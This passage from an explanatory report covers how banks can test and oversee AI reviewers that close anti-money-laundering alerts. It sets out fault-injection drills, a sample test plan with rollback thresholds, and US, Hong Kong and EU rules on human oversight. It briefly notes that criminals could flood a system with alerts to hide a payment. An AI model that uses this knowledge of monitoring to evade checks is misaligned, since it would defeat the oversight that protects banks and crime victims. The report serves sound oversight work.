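The methods so far assume that the system is working as designed. In fault injection, testers break part of it to see whether anyone notices, how long that takes and what happens to the alerts in the meantime. *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), calls for end-to-end testing before and after a bank introduces a monitoring system.

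Tsegai and colleagues tested security agents by replaying an attack, which is a useful model for testing a whole chain of controls. However, they scored only what happened after an alert, so a step in the attack that triggered no rule didn't count as a miss. A team that uses the method to test a whole chain should count those steps as misses too.

The failures at UBS Financial Services suggest several ways to test for a broken data feed. The firm tested its data quality before launching a new monitoring system in March 2021, but only began to understand the gaps in the feed about a year later, after FinCEN's investigation prompted it to look. Staff could have sent a small marked transfer through each payment route, under each label, and checked that all of them reached the monitoring system. One transfer would have been enough to expose the label change that kept some transfers out. Random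 losses take more transfers to detect. If 5% of transfers disappear, staff need to send about 60 for a 95% chance of losing at least one.

Testers should also delete individual fields during a drill to see whether an AI reviewer investigates the blank or ignores it. Until April 2019, the firm gave a moderate risk rating to dollar transfers whose destination country its software couldn't recognise, even though some of those countries might have been high-risk. A consultant later found that nearly 20% of a sample of outgoing foreign-currency transfers had no address for the recipient.

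Another drill simulates a silent model update, in which a vendor replaces the model without telling the bank. The bank can run the same 200 labelled alerts through the reviewer every day and compare its decisions one by one, to watch for a drop in recall like the one in Tan and colleagues' fraud tests.

Suppose that 11 decisions change overnight. Ten are flags on real crimes, which the reviewer used to uphold and now closes, and one is a correction. Accuracy has fallen by only 4.5 points, but such an uneven split would happen about 1% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the bank should first measure how many decisions change when the model stays the same. For the drill, a tester switches models without warning the team and measures how long they take to notice.

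In a surge drill, testers triple the number of alerts for a day and check whether the reviewer runs out of time, whether analysts become careless and what happens to alerts that nobody reaches. The worst result is that the system closes an alert because of a timeout, since a criminal could cause a surge on purpose to hide one payment. Testers should also switch off a rule and see who notices that its alerts have stopped. At Starling Bank, a similar gap in alerts lasted seven months.

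Drills can interfere with real alerts, so testers should use a copy of the system where they can. If a drill runs on the live system, someone has to keep watching the real queue and remove the marked transfers before they trigger a report to the authorities.

### A test plan for one bank

Suppose the million payments in the example are one month's traffic, and the bank wants to let its AI reviewer close alerts. In the first month, the reviewer runs in shadow mode while analysts keep making the decisions. The bank applies the tests below, with limits chosen so that a chain that works properly would rarely fail.

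| Test | Size | Expected result | Result that requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded crimes among incoming payments | 375 | 300 flagged, 285 upheld | Fewer than 280 flagged: repair the detector. 25 or more closed by the reviewer: roll it back |
| Blind re-examination of random closures | 1,000 | About 2 wrong | 7 or more wrong: roll back the reviewer |
| Payments just below the threshold | 3,000 | About 10 crimes | 20 or more crimes: lower the threshold |
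| Fixed set of labelled alerts | 200 a day | Only the usual variation | Clearly more crimes closed: restore the previous model |
| Marked transfers | One per route and label each week | All arrive complete | Any loss: stop automatic closures on that route |

A reviewer that really upholds 95% of flagged crimes has only about a 1% chance of failing the seeded test. If its sensitivity has dropped to 90%, it will fail about 86% of the time. The closure test is much weaker, and would detect a drop to 90% only about 16% of the time and a drop to 80% about 78% of the time. The bank still needs the closure test because the closures include real crimes of kinds nobody thought to plant.

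The seeded crimes should cover many patterns, such as 15 with 25 cases each. If the detector flags about 20 cases of each pattern, a reviewer could wrongly close 15 of the 20 for one pattern and still score 95% overall. The bank should investigate any pattern in which the reviewer closes five or more cases. A reviewer that wrongly closed 5% of cases regardless of pattern would trigger an investigation in about 4% of tests.

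To produce the blind labels, staff mix the 1,000 closures with 200 upheld alerts and 50 seeded crimes. Two investigators examine each file separately, without seeing the AI's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. At 20 minutes a file, the two examinations take about 830 hours, or nearly half a year of one person's work. The seeded crimes show how reliable the investigators are. If they recognise only 40 of the 50, the bank should assume they also miss about a fifth of the wrong closures. The below-threshold test takes another 1,000 hours, so the bank might repeat it only once a year.

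If the first month goes well, the reviewer first closes a random tenth of the alerts it judges harmless. This limits the expected number of missed crimes to about four a month instead of 40. The bank can then increase the share in stages, repeating the seeded and closure tests each month.

In a rollback, the AI reviewer stops closing alerts, and staff re-examine those it has closed since the last successful test. But returning to full human review may be impossible. If analysts have time for only 3,000 of the 20,780 alerts, they could still use the AI to rank them, work down from the top and leave the rest open. The bank should agree on this fallback before launch, because managers with no alternative to the AI will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

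A healthy chain will sometimes fail a test. If the bank runs two tests a month, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it has about a one-in-five chance of an unnecessary rollback in any year. It should stop automatic closures as soon as a test fails, then repeat the test with new cases before deciding whether to replace the reviewer.

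## What do laws and supervisors require when AI clears the alerts?

None of the main rules in the United States, Hong Kong or the European Union flatly forbids banks from letting AI close an alert without human involvement. The clearest limit applies to online platforms, which may not use automation alone to decide EU users' complaints. A company is always responsible for its AI's decisions, but most rules on testing are general or voluntary.

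### Two layers, one of them outside the guidance

American bank supervisors issued their main guidance on models in 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. A 2021 statement explained how that guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

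The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a trained classifier that raises alerts but not an LLM agent that closes them.

The guidance also excludes rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them, so if the first layer consists of fixed rules, both layers may be outside the guidance. Some rules are hard to classify. For example, a bank that sets its threshold a certain number of standard deviations above the average is using statistics, even though the rule is simple.

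The guidance also sets looser expectations for the models it covers than it did before April. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell compares the two versions in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The old guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The new guidance sets no schedule and calls only for the people who challenge a model to have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. However, it treats models that help a bank meet legal requirements as generally riskier, which would include most money-laundering detectors.

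LLM agents are still subject to supervision even though the guidance leaves them out. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks must manage these systems under general risk-management expectations, and that supervisors can act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from a badly managed model. The OCC's order against Community Federal Savings Bank, whose automated triage wrongly closed some alerts, shows that a supervisor can penalise a bank for the result whatever technology produced it.

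But general duties give a bank little help in deciding how much testing is enough. A bank that finds no errors in 300 closed alerts might consider its reviewer safe, while an examiner might consider the sample too small. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI on their own. In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they don't seem to have done so as of early December 2026.

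### What examiners may ask

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators were raising AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

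The OCC (2026) followed in November with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, so it partly fills the gap that the April guidance left.

Under the framework, a bank may rank its AI systems by the harm they could do and the decisions they take over from people, rather than by how sophisticated they are. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a weak model that closes alerts by itself would need tighter controls than a strong one that drafts recommendations. The difference could be small in practice if analysts approve nearly every recommendation.

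Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human control: a "human in the loop", who approves each decision before it takes effect, and a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. The right level of control may depend on the possible harm, the number of decisions and how easily the bank can reverse them.

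These factors can conflict when AI closes alerts. A bank with 18,000 closures a month could argue that only monitoring is practical. The bank can reopen any alert, but a wrong closure is reversible in practice only if someone discovers it. An examiner should therefore ask how often the bank checks its closures before accepting the argument for monitoring alone.

The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. This is good advice for overseeing an AI reviewer, since a high share of correct closures can hide missed crimes. The framework also suggests treating a system's dependence on other systems as a risk factor, so an examiner might ask whether the detector and the reviewer use the same data.

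But the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework's effect will depend on which questions examiners ask and what they do about weak answers.

### FinCEN's proposal

American law requires banks to have a money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit function that tests the programme. These duties apply whether a person or an AI closes the alerts. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) notes that the duty to run the programme must remain with people in the United States whom supervisors can reach, so a bank can't pass the responsibility to a foreign software vendor.

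In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to change how it enforces these duties. If a bank has designed its programme properly, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. When deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider factors including whether the bank uses innovative tools such as AI that demonstrate the programme's effectiveness, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

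This gives banks a reason to adopt AI, but a bank shouldn't earn credit just for buying an AI reviewer. To show that the agent makes its programme more effective, the bank would need evidence about how well crimes are detected, such as the share of seeded cases that its agent and its analysts each uphold.

The focus on systemic failures could also affect people and AI differently. Suppose that ten analysts wrongly close a total of 40 alerts about crimes, and an AI agent wrongly closes the same number. The analysts' mistakes may be scattered across many kinds of case, while the agent may have accepted the same false invoice 40 times. FinCEN could more easily call the agent's mistakes systemic, even though the analysts missed just as many crimes. How it would treat such a case is unknown.

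The proposal would keep independent testing. The testers would have to be independent of the bank's anti-money-laundering staff, avoid conflicts of interest and assess whether the programme is effective. They would also have to use objective criteria, because FinCEN doesn't want auditors to replace a bank's judgement of its risks with their own. An auditor could still count how many closed alerts the bank should have escalated under its own procedures. But if those procedures allow weak explanations, an auditor might hesitate to challenge them.

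FinCEN says it shares the industry's concern that applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering systems is burdensome, and it plans to work with bank supervisors on this. The final rules could therefore reduce the pressure to validate even conventional detectors.

As of early December, the rule doesn't seem to be final. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposals on 26 October. Until the rule is final, the existing duties apply. FinCEN's $125 million penalty against UBS Financial Services in August shows how expensive monitoring failures can be.

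Regulators have made it easier for a second layer to gather new evidence. In September FinCEN and the bank supervisors confirmed that staff may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, as long as they don't reveal the existence of a suspicious activity report. Such questions were already legal, but a cautious bank might have avoided them. The same restriction would apply to an AI agent that contacts customers.

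### Hong Kong's boards

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority holds boards and senior management responsible whenever AI influences a risk assessment or a decision. A bank must be able to explain how its models work and how it checks their results. It must also explain how it manages bias, over-reliance on the model, and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as customers and criminals change their behaviour).

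The HKMA doesn't forbid automatic closure, and one bank in its 2024 review already used it. In its June 2026 report, the HKMA asks boards for evidence that AI improves detection as well as reducing unnecessary alerts, so a bank that measured only its falling workload would still lack the evidence on detection.

The report also calls for a board-approved statement of how much AI risk the bank will accept, live monitoring of models, and scenario tests at least once a year. The OCC, by contrast, tells its examiners that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI. The HKMA plans to track each bank's progress over 24 months, which gives its requests some force. But the HKMA sets no maximum rate of wrong closures and no minimum sample size. A bank could also run its annual scenario tests on each layer separately.

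### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has a firmer rule for online platforms. Article 20 of its Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt.

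The rule applies to the complaint rather than the original decision, so AI can still remove a post or dismiss a user's report without human review. A user whose report is dismissed can complain too. The right therefore covers harmless posts that a platform wrongly removed and harmful posts that it wrongly cleared, but a cleared post is covered only if someone reported it.

Article 20(6) is unclear about what counts as supervision. It sets no minimum time for each complaint and doesn't specify whether a person must read the post before approving the AI's recommendation. A platform could employ qualified staff who accept nearly all of the AI's recommendations. The near-instant rejections that Meta's users describe would raise the question of adequate supervision in the EU, but the law doesn't cover the American and Canadian cases described earlier.

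Platforms must also publish the number of complaints, the median time taken to decide them and how often they reversed a decision. Their reports must include indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. These figures are useful, but they don't show how many complaints a person read or how often the reviewer repeated the first layer's mistake.

In preliminary findings in October 2025, the European Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or supply supporting evidence. It did not find that Meta had unlawfully automated its decisions on appeals. Meta disputed that it had broken the law.

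The Commission's objection may matter more for independence than the rule about automation does, because a person who sees only the removed post has the same evidence as the model that removed it. The Oversight Board has since also called for letting users explain their side.

### Systems the AI Act leaves out

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard or reverse the system's output. Awareness alone may not help much, since many people in the experiments described earlier followed wrong advice even when they had evidence against it.

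But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and hardly any systems that review flags are in that category. The act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. It doesn't include banks' money-laundering monitoring or ordinary content moderation. The list does cover safety components of critical infrastructure, but the act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity from those components. A bank would probably come under Article 14 if it also used its fraud model's score to decide who gets a loan.

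The duties for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date.

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, is more relevant to banks. It allows them to use AI in their decisions but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they accept, refuse or keep a customer, or change how closely they check one. It doesn't specifically mention closing a monitoring alert, though a supervisor might treat some closures as decisions to keep a customer.

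These European rules mostly protect the person a decision might harm. A customer who loses an account can challenge the bank, but a customer whose alert the AI wrongly closes has no reason to object. The victims of any crime will probably never know that the bank had an alert. Finding wrongly closed alerts is therefore mainly up to supervisors and auditors.

### Does any rule require independent errors?

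| Rule | May AI clear a flag alone? | Who is responsible? | What testing does it call for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, April 2026 | Not addressed; LLM agents are out of scope | The bank | Validation and monitoring of covered models, with no fixed schedule; not enforceable |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Yes, with controls that depend on the possible harm | The bank | Testing in proportion to the risk; sets no requirements for banks |
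| FinCEN programme rules and proposal | No explicit ban | The bank, through people in the United States | Independent testing, which existing law already requires |
| HKMA's expectations | Yes, with safeguards | The board and senior management | Validation, live monitoring and annual scenario tests |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Yes at first review, but not when deciding a complaint | The platform | Published accuracy indicators; yearly outside audits for the largest platforms |
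| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Seldom applies to these systems | The supplier and the company using the system | Human oversight that takes account of automation bias |

None of these rules requires evidence that the two layers make different mistakes. Where they call for independence, they mean that a system's testers shouldn't be the people who built or run it. An independent auditor could approve a detector and a reviewer that each have a low error rate without checking whether both miss the same crimes.

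The closest requirement is in another part of Article 14. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. The rule keeps one person's opinion from influencing the other's, but the same blurred photograph may still mislead both, and the rule doesn't require anyone to measure how often that happens.

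Supervisors could ask for such a measurement without a new law. An OCC examiner could ask a bank to run the same seeded crimes through both layers and report how many each layer missed and how many both missed. The HKMA could make this part of the annual scenario tests. The number of crimes that both layers missed would also be the kind of objective criterion that FinCEN wants auditors to use.

A legal limit on the correlation between the layers' errors would be worse, because a bank could meet it by choosing a weaker reviewer that makes more mistakes, but different ones. Small banks might also have too few confirmed crimes to estimate the correlation reliably, and would have to rely on seeded cases or data pooled with other banks.
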